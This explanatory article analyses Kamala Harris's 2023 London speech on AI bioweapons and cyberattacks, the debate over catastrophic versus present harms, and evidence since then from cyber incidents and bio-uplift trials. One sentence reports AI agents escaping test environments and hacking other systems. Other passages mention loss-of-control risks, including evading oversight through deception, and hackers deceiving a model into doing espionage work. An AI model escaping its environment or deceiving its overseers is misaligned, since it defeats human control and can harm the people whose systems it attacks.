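# Kamala Harris's November 2023 warning about AI bioweapons and cyberattacks

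## What Harris said in London, and the setting

On 1 November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, gave a speech about artificial intelligence (AI) at the US Embassy in London. She warned that AI could bring cyberattacks and biological weapons grave enough to endanger humanity. She also argued that AI was already harming individual people, and that AI safety had to cover those harms too. The passage on dangers is a small part of the roughly 16-minute speech, and people have mostly quoted it in pieces.

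Harris was in Britain for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the house north of London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had announced the summit in June. Shortly before that, as ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering* (2023) recounts, hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed a one-sentence letter that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak made a similar comparison at the summit, telling reporters that AI "may pose risks on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war", according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a joint declaration there with the European Union.

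Two days before the London speech, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI, with Harris introducing him. He used the Defense Production Act, a law for emergencies such as war, to make companies tell the government about their largest AI systems and share the results of safety tests. At the signing, Biden spoke of hackers and of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but he spent longer on deepfakes (images, videos or recordings that AI has made or altered to show real people doing or saying things they did not) and on bias in decisions about housing, benefits and jobs (Biden and Harris 2023, *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment*). Addressing both very large and everyday dangers was therefore administration policy before Harris left for London. A new order rescinded Biden's on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service,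 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

Harris played a real part in that policy, though it is easy to overstate. In May 2023 she met the heads of the leading AI companies, and in July she met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders. The Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024) includes a Politico report in which White House officials said she had pressed colleagues from June onwards for a timetable for the executive order. Angus Colwell wrote in a hostile piece for the Spectator, a British magazine, that Biden had put her "in charge of artificial intelligence". Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, was more careful, writing in Digital Planet's *If Kamala Harris Was the Czar of Anything, It Would Be AI* (2024) that she did the work of an "AI czar" but never held the title.

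About 250 guests from companies, civil society, universities and other governments heard the speech, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023), written on behalf of the travelling press. Former British prime minister Theresa May was among them.

### The passage, step by step

Harris began with the benefits of AI: new medicines, better harvests and help against climate change. She then said AI could also do "profound harm". Her examples ran from "AI-enabled cyberattacks at a scale beyond anything we have seen before" all the way to "AI-formulated bio-weapons" that might put millions of lives at risk. Her wording presents these as the ends of a range, so they are examples, and there may be other dangers in between.

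Harris said that people often call these dangers existential "because, of course, they could endanger the very existence of humanity". She attributed the label to others, and researchers use "existential" in a stricter sense than she did. But her "of course" suggests that she accepted the reason for the label herself. Her next sentence supports this reading, since it says that the threats, "without question, are profound" and demand global action. A weapon that endangers millions of people does not necessarily endanger the species, and she did not address that difference.

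Harris then turned to "additional threats" that were already causing harm and that, to many people, "also feel existential". She used four rhetorical questions to argue that such harm can be existential for an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, for the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and for democracy when the public cannot tell fact from fiction.

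Harris concluded that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", in which she included threats to humanity as a whole and threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable. She introduced this definition with "I offer", as a proposal to a summit whose host had a narrower subject in mind. She did not rank the dangers or say how to divide money or attention among them.

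### What she left out

In this passage, Harris said what AI "could" do, but not how likely it was, when it might happen, or whether any system in 2023 could already do it. She attached a time only to the present harms, with the word "currently". Because the warning has no deadline, it is safe to give and hard to refute, but later evidence can still show whether AI helps attackers, and by how much.

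She also did not mention loss of control, meaning harm from AI systems that act against human wishes and that people cannot stop or correct. Both of her examples read most naturally as misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm with AI's help. An "AI-enabled" attack suggests an attacker using AI as a tool, and someone still has to make and release a weapon that AI has formulated. Her wording does not strictly rule out an AI system acting alone, but nothing in it suggests this.

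Harris's omission of loss of control stands out because the official documents of that week covered it. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text of Biden's order, gives three examples of how a powerful general-purpose model could pose a serious security risk: it might help non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyber operations, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Harris's two examples match the first two but not the third, so citing the London speech as a warning about runaway AI adds to what she said. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also names both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control".

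### Which wording to cite

Several versions of the passage are in circulation. Harris's office released extracts before she spoke, and some newspapers worked from those. Reuters published a fuller report afterwards, by MacAskill and Coulter (2023), in *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum' of AI*. The differences are small:

| Version | The two examples | The reason for "existential" | The fourth question |
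|---|---|---|---|
| Archived transcript | "From" one "to" the other | "because, of course, they could" | "mis- and disinformation" |
| Advance extracts | "from" one "to" the other | "because they could" | Absent |
| Reuters report | Two quotations joined by the reporters' own "or" | "because they could" | "myths and disinformation" |

The "or" makes the two ends of a range into alternatives, and omitting "of course" makes Harris sound a little less committed to the claim about humanity. "Myths" is a mishearing. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI* printed parts of the advance text as though she had spoken them word for word. Shortened quotations also often drop the last word of "beyond anything we have seen before", which is a misquotation but doesn't change the meaning.

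The transcript on the archived Biden White House website is the version to cite. The American Presidency Project, an online collection of presidential documents, has the same wording under the title *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023).

### Half a quotation

If the passage is quoted only up to "But let us be clear", Harris appears to be warning of extinction. A Reuters preview by MacAskill did roughly this on the morning of the speech, quoting her on cyberattacks and bioweapons but leaving out the present harms, although the extracts mentioned them. In July 2024, when she was about to become the Democratic candidate for president, Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* opened by reporting that she had acknowledged AI might "endanger the very existence of humanity". That is accurate, but a reader would not guess from it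 that she had used the point to introduce another, about present harms.

When quoted only from the turn onward, Harris appears to dismiss the risk of extinction. Tech.co's *What Kamala Harris's "Friendly" Relationship With Big Tech Could Mean* set two of her four questions as a display quotation and placed them at the summit instead of the embassy. The Republican National Committee circulated a clip with the question about disinformation and a line about the benefits of AI (Washington Examiner, 2023). Colwell, however, had heard the whole speech. In *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI*, he granted that she had acknowledged the danger to everyone's lives, if not explicitly, but still concluded that she had joined the camp that regards talk of extinction as a cover for the real problem of bias. Her words do not support that conclusion, since she called the large threats profound and the others "additional".

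A background note that the White House gave reporters before the speech shows that Harris deliberately paired catastrophic threats with present harms. As Bilbassy-Charters relayed it, officials knew that many people in the debate wanted an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats, and Harris meant to argue that governments "can and must address both categories of harm". According to the note, the argument came from a question she often asked about AI: "existential to whom?" The White House explained that the catastrophic risks were existential to humanity, while the present harms could feel that way to individuals. At Bletchley the next day, Harris again told reporters that existential threats should also be defined by "who they may harm" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*).

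Harris deliberately paired the large threats with present harms, but she did not stress them equally. The note presents the large threats as common ground and the present harms as what she had come to London to talk about. The White House's *ICYMI*, a press summary issued after the speech, mentioned neither cyberattacks nor bioweapons. A further briefing, in Green (2023), *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*, described the full spectrum she would raise at the summit as threats to individuals, communities, institutions and democracy, and no longer included humanity as a whole. So those who heard mainly the second half were wrong about her claims but had a fair sense of her emphasis.

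### The announcements, and the complaint about timing

Harris had also brought news. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023) gives the details:

- A US AI safety institute, a government body to test advanced AI models for dangers, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its work would include tests for dangerous capabilities, but also guidance on labelling AI-generated content and on discrimination by algorithms.
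- The support of 30 more countries for an American declaration on military AI, which called for legal review, testing and respect for the laws of war. Britain, France, Germany and Japan had joined; China had not.
- More than $200 million from ten foundations, Ford and MacArthur among them, for work on democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, transparency and international rules.

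She also announced draft rules for the federal government's own use of AI. The institute's duties covered both halves of her argument. The foundations' funding was aimed more at the second half, since none of its five themes specifically concerned weapons or cyberattacks.

Harris spoke on the opening day of Sunak's summit at Bletchley, some 50 miles away. Some British executives and lawmakers suspected Washington of trying to overshadow him. According to MacAskill and Coulter, Harris had also invited research groups to a closed meeting at the embassy, which meant some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of a London AI company, complained that this "undermines the core focus here". Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the timing was "insensitive" because Sunak was trying to show that Britain led the field.

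British officials denied any grievance, though one admitted to Reuters that they would rather guests did not leave early. Another told Bloomberg that the Americans had disclosed their plans for an institute months before and had meant the announcement to coincide with the summit, which is evidence that they were not trying to surprise their hosts. They may still have wanted the attention. Harris's aides told Politico that she intended to present the American approach as the blueprint for other countries, including Britain.

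Sunak politely praised the speech when he met Harris at Downing Street that evening, telling her, "Your speech today was incredibly significant" (Harris 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting with Prime Minister*). Matt Clifford, his lead official for the summit, responded to its substance. In a Politico report reprinted by the Tech Oversight Project, he called the distinction between short-term and long-term risks "overblown". He said companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than the current ones, and he counted the dangers of those models as near-term too.

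## Which AI dangers should come first

Matt Clifford thought people made too much of the divide between near and distant dangers. Many others in 2023 thought it mattered a good deal, because governments were deciding what their AI policies and institutes would be for. Some wanted them to put catastrophic risks first, others wanted them to start with present harms, and Harris asked for both. The best-known people who warned of extinction accepted that present harms were real, but several of their critics denied that there was a real risk of extinction.

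### The case for catastrophic risks

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, before Sunak's summit. The signatories call for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority". The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

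The signatories called preventing extinction a priority but did not rank it against biased algorithms or deepfakes. A week later, the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, wrote in its newsletter that bias and misinformation also needed attention. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, objected only to working on nothing else, saying in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that it would be "reckless to exclusively prioritize present harms".

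Sunak (2023) was more cautious still in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered six days before Harris spoke. He warned that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders had to act even on an unlikely risk because the consequences would be so serious, particularly when the developers themselves were warning of it.

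The philosopher Huw Price (2024) developed this reasoning further in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it. Anyone who dismisses the risk of extinction must therefore be very sure, because a mistake could end humanity, but a modest reason is enough to investigate it. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, Price used the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he put at about one in 10 million flights.

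A one-in-10-million chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to an expected loss of 800 lives, which is serious but smaller than many dangers that governments already handle. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is 400 million. The 5% figure comes from a survey cited in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), in which the median machine learning researcher gave that probability to an outcome such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. Price's principle is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend, because that depends on a probability which, as he concedes, comes from contested expert judgement.

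Colwell's attack on Harris in the Spectator was on the same side but much rougher. He complained that she had fallen back on the familiar language of civil rights when the real issue might be that "this poorly-programmed technology might kill all of us, everyone, damn our rights". This is a serious point, since people need to survive to have rights. But he gave no reason to think extinction likely, and he mocked the one measure in her speech that someone with his fears should have wanted, joking that companies would submit their safety tests so that "Joe and Kamala can mark their homework". Sunak had used the same image the week before to argue the opposite, that governments must do the testing because companies should not mark their own homework.

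### The case for present harms

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made the bluntest statement on the other side. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), they listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They wrote that these, "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity", were the real threat. They also listed discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers.

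In the revised version, Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Hanna call much of the research behind the extinction warnings junk science because it comes from company laboratories, outsiders cannot reproduce it, and the companies keep their training data secret. The complaint about secrecy was fair. But they also held that language models cannot reason and amount to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", after the fortune-telling toy. Models have since solved hard new problems, which undermines that premise and removes much of the support for their confidence that the large dangers are imaginary. The harms they list are still harms, even if the large dangers are real too.

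In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Bender and her co-authors also traced AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". On this argument, the companies that sell today's AI systems may escape scrutiny if attention shifts to what a future system might do by itself.

A Nature editorial made a similar point in June 2023. The editors thought that talk of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race to build one, attracted investors, weakened the case for regulation, and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Price called the editorial "little short of reckless" because the editors had impugned the motives of leading scientists without having comparable expertise. Price has the stronger argument on the substance, since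 a warning can be convenient for a company and still be true, but he said less about the editors' concern over who dominates the discussion.

A milder version of the case accepts the existential risk but gives it lower priority. A 2025 article for Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that because resources are limited, policymakers and researchers should spend "the bulk of their time and energy" on more urgent risks while still learning to understand the existential threat. This position is easier to defend than Bender and Hanna's, but it depends on the large dangers staying distant, which can change.

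### The case for both

In July 2023, Harris met with civil rights leaders, including Alexandra Reeve Givens, the head of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). According to the text that CDT (2023) published, Givens warned that focusing on generative AI, or on the long-term risks of very capable models, might distract from the ways AI was already affecting Americans. She wanted the administration to keep up its work on consumer harms "even as you address other AI issues too".

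Givens also spoke of a "false choice", but she meant the choice between preventing harm and encouraging innovation. She asked for rules on how the federal government buys and uses AI, a directive against discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, more resources to fight fraud, and stronger enforcement by existing agencies. In London, Harris announced draft rules on federal AI use, which addressed the first request, although officials were already working on them when Givens spoke.

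Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, took the extinction warnings seriously and still wanted people to discuss present harms. Although Price criticized Nature, he thought that regulators would handicap themselves by looking at only one kind of risk, partly because decisions made now limit later choices.

Calling for action on both kinds of danger does not tell anyone how to divide resources between them. Some measures address both. An independent body that inspects a model before release can check it for dangerous biological knowledge and for bias. But testing whether a model can help design a pathogen and auditing a health insurer's software usually require different specialists, and Harris never proposed a rule for deciding how many of each to hire.

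### What "existential" means

Much of the dispute over the speech is about the word "existential". Researchers usually follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, in which an existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under this definition, humanity has to die out or permanently lose most of its potential. The University of Washington press release *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, about ethicists who object to such warnings, gives the phrase as "permanently or drastically", which would include any severe setback, even a temporary one.

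Harris called the bioweapons she described a threat to "the very existence of humanity", but a danger to "millions" of lives is, in the researchers' terms, a catastrophic risk and falls well short of an existential one. Ten million deaths would be about 0.1% of humanity, and 80 million would be about 1%. A pathogen that can kill ten million people might go on to kill many more, and a bad enough pandemic might bring down governments and food supplies. Harris's claim about humanity's existence depends on some such further step, which she didn't supply.

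A more damaging charge is that Harris used "existential" in two senses. When she speaks of cyberattacks and bioweapons, the word refers to the survival of humanity. Shortly afterwards, she asks whether a man's loss of his health plan is not "existential for him". If she was arguing that existential threats demand action, and that his loss is existential and so demands action on the same footing, the argument fails because the word changes meaning between the two claims.

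Harris told reporters at Bletchley on 2 November that "the definition of an existential threat may differ depending on who is involved", which answers part of the charge. On this reading, a threat is always existential *to* someone, just as a substance is always poisonous to some creature. The word "existential" keeps the same meaning whether the victim is the species or one old man.

I think this clears her of a rhetorical trick only by weakening the word "existential". If a threat can be existential to one person, the word no longer conveys how many people are in danger, or the urgency of a threat to all humanity. The examples also fit unevenly. Losing medical care can literally end a life, and disinformation could in principle end a democracy, but a wrongly imprisoned father's family continues to exist, however terrible its situation. Harris had allowed for this in the speech by saying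 that such harms "feel" existential. That distinction was easily lost, as in the New York Times headline "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris", which appears in the American Presidency Project's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*.

Harris's conclusion does not depend on the word "existential". Governments have a duty to prevent grave harm to individuals as well as to whole populations, and nobody expects the police to stop investigating assaults until they have dealt with terrorism. Asking "existential to whom?" also raises the question of who gets to define safety. When a reporter asked whether other leaders were coming round to considering the full spectrum of risks, Harris answered that she had wanted civil society to have "an equal voice at the table". Nature had similarly complained that executives were dominating the debate, but it also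 dismissed the existential risk, which Harris did not.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a distinction that could also join the two halves, though Harris did not use it. Decisive existential risks strike in a single event, while in accumulative ones many smaller harms weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock. On this view, disinformation could contribute to an existential catastrophe even in Bostrom's sense. The idea is speculative, and it fits Harris's question about democracy far better than her three about individuals.

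### Whether one worry displaces the other

Givens, Bender and Hanna feared that attention to distant dangers would draw attention away from present ones. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens among the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, then 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender and registered their hypotheses in advance.

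Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about AI's existential risks, another only about its immediate harms, and a third only about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

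The headlines about existential risks raised concern about those risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, but they did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points, though the effect weakened when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

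In the second experiment, however, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It disappeared in the larger third experiment, where the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points and the reported figures imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but a large one looks unlikely, at least from a single reading.

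That is useful evidence against a common assumption about the public, but much weaker evidence about governments. The participants could rate every danger highly without giving anything up, whereas a minister who funds one programme may have to refuse another, and a parliament has limited time for legislation. A few headlines read on one afternoon also can't show the effect of years of coverage or lobbying. Hoes was cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

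Present harms may hold people's attention more easily than distant ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages were about closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical interest in the answer. Still, their finding suggests that the pensioner and the young father were sensible examples for Harris to choose, as a politician who wanted to be heard.

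### What governments kept

The distraction argument matters most for budgets and laws, so what happened to the institutions is a better test of it than any survey. The record does not clearly support either side.

Biden's executive order had covered both catastrophic risks and present harms. At Bletchley, Harris said it was meant to serve as a model for other nations. Donald Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, so both sets of provisions lost presidential backing without one having displaced the other.

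The institutes changed more selectively. Sunak had promised that the British one would study the whole range of risks, from bias and misinformation to the gravest dangers. Harris called the same range the "full spectrum" a week later. In February 2025 the next British government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks, added a team on criminal misuse such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

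The American institute that Harris had announced in London became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name as its British counterpart had. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. Its new tasks did not include guidance on discrimination, which had been part of the original plan.

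Critics who had feared for the work on bias were thus right about the outcome, but there is little sign of the cause they had predicted. The officials who narrowed the institutes' work did not argue that extinction mattered more than discrimination. British ministers spoke of national security and crime, and Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, complained that security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. According to Brookings, policymakers at the 2025 Paris AI summit also moved away from existential risks. The subjects that kept the most support were misuses of AI that affect national security, namely the cyberattacks and bioweapons Harris had given as examples of the large threats.

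### Harris in Seoul

Harris returned to the subject on 14 October 2026 at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul. According to *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, she named three existential dangers: cybersecurity threats, AI-enabled weapons, and systems that escape human control. She had not included the third in the passage from her London speech.

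The next day, Harris published her own text, *American Leadership and the Future of Alliances* (2026), in which she wrote that the world had not faced an existential risk of such scale and complexity since the arrival of nuclear weapons. She listed bioweapons, cyberattacks that could paralyse financial, energy and health systems, and loss of control, in which "agents go rogue". As in London, she credited the warning to others, "by the industry's own admission", and put bioweapons that could kill "millions" under the heading of existential risk without explaining how millions of deaths would threaten humanity's existence.

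Her demands had grown to include a slowdown in developing the most advanced AI, independent testing, an emergency shut-off, and talks with China on slowing the pace. She called the voluntary promises that companies made in 2023 a starting point, and criticised those in Washington who would let the companies regulate themselves.

Harris's text still addresses present harms, although the Reuters report gives only the large dangers and could leave readers thinking she had adopted Colwell's view and dropped her other concerns. She wrote that the slowdown should allow time for safeguards under which "privacy is paramount" and "equal access to opportunity is guaranteed". Both aims come from the civil rights side of her London speech, though she now attached them to a much stronger warning about the large dangers.

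## Cyberattacks and bioweapons since the speech

In November 2023 there was little evidence that AI had made either cyberattacks or biological weapons more dangerous. According to foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, the International AI Safety Report, which scientists from many countries write for governments, still treated AI's part in cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025. The 2026 edition describes real incidents, including attacks in which state hackers had AI do part of the work. On biology, a classroom exercise in 2023 had shown that chatbots would give out relevant information. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, notes that the exercise produced no controlled estimate of whether the information helped anyone.

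Hackers now use AI against real targets. For bioweapons, the evidence still comes mostly from experiments, and their results point in different directions.

### Cyberattacks

When Harris warned of cyberattacks "at a scale beyond anything we have seen before", she could have meant more attacks at once or more damage from each. AI might let one criminal break into fifty companies in a week without making any break-in worse than those of ten years ago.

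In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed that hackers were using its coding tool for espionage. It was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a "small number" of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

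Other experts were sceptical. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports doubts about how independently the AI had worked, and some researchers in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* suspected that the claims were a marketing tactic. Anthropic's account supports part of this criticism. The 80–90% figure measures labour, and people still chose the targets, built the system that directed the model and deceived the model about what it was doing. The model also invented some login details and presented public information as secret. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its statement about the speed of the attack. The AI's exact share of the work is therefore uncertain, but the critics did not dispute that AI speeds up attacks.

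By 2026 this way of working had spread well beyond state hackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals used AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves) to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In another, thieves gained access to airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes two people, apparently undergraduates in China, who used groups of agents to target about fifty organisations.

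Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such attacks are. The cases involved very small groups running campaigns that, in the company's judgement, would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The Next Web described the change as cheaper attacks rather than new kinds of attack.

None of those hackers used Anthropic's strongest models. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how the company announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to a few major technology companies, which were to use it to secure their software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*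 (2026) reported that cybersecurity specialists were reacting more calmly than governments, and that some thought the alarm was overblown.

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* The group treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities, since an attacker needs both. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

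Its conclusions about finding flaws were less certain. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above, but companies were also spending far more to find them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

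*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace.

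No catastrophe followed the release of Mythos Preview, but few people could use it, so this is weak evidence about the effects of wider access. Epoch AI expected that if such abilities became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. In the same month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these abilities from people who would misuse them.

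Anthropic and OpenAI have also disclosed that AI agents left test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents are closer to loss of control, which Harris did not mention in London, than to the misuse she described.

NotPetya is an obvious comparison for damage. Russian military hackers released the destructive program in Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread around the world, crippling companies including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A White House assessment estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. Anthropic has reported no comparable damage from the attacks it has disclosed. If Harris meant damage, her warning has not come true so far.

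Harris's warning holds up better if she meant the number of attacks, although NotPetya hit a great many organisations without any AI by copying itself from one machine to the next. NotPetya did much the same thing to every victim, whereas AI agents can attack dozens of different networks at once and adapt to each with little human direction. This ability is new and fits the direction Harris predicted, but nobody has published a count showing that the total number of attacks is unprecedented.

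### Bioweapons

"AI-formulated bio-weapons" could also mean two things. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might advise a person who is trying to make a known pathogen. Or a specialised design tool might propose a biological sequence that does not exist in nature. "Formulated" fits the design tool better, but the controlled experiments since the speech have mostly tested advice from language models.

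Design tools had already caused alarm before Harris spoke. In 2022 researchers had a drug-discovery program design toxic molecules instead of medicines, and it generated 40,000 within six hours (MIT Technology Review, *AIが生物兵器を生む日*). Those chemicals existed only on a computer. In August 2026 a Stanford team went further and reported a synthetic virus that AI had designed. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) call it the first time anyone had used AI to create an organism not seen in nature.

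So AI can now literally formulate a virus, but a skilled university team did this, and a new virus can't necessarily spread among people or make them ill. Bettelheim and Owens also cite researchers from several universities who complain that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. Nobody has tested design tools in trials comparable to those run on chatbots, so the size of this danger is harder to judge.

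#### Advice from chatbots

Researchers measure the danger of AI advice as uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with AI than with other available tools, usually the internet. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early exercise by RAND, an American research institute, in which teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. RAND wrote that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists against treating this as conclusive. Only 15 groups took part, and they only produced plans, so the exercise could not show whether anyone could carry one out. It is now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed so much.

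Since the speech, AI has overtaken most specialists on written questions. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, did better than 94% of virologists on laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with the novices, who were evidently not using them as well as they could.

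Making a virus takes physical work, and the results in real laboratories look quite different. In a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), participants with AI tended to do better, but the group was too small to support a firm conclusion.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, participants worked on tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic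 sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but had to work out the methods themselves.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (69% against 55%) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

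This trial is the best available evidence on whether chatbots help amateurs do laboratory work. It counts against a large effect from the models of mid-2025 but does not rule out a smaller one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

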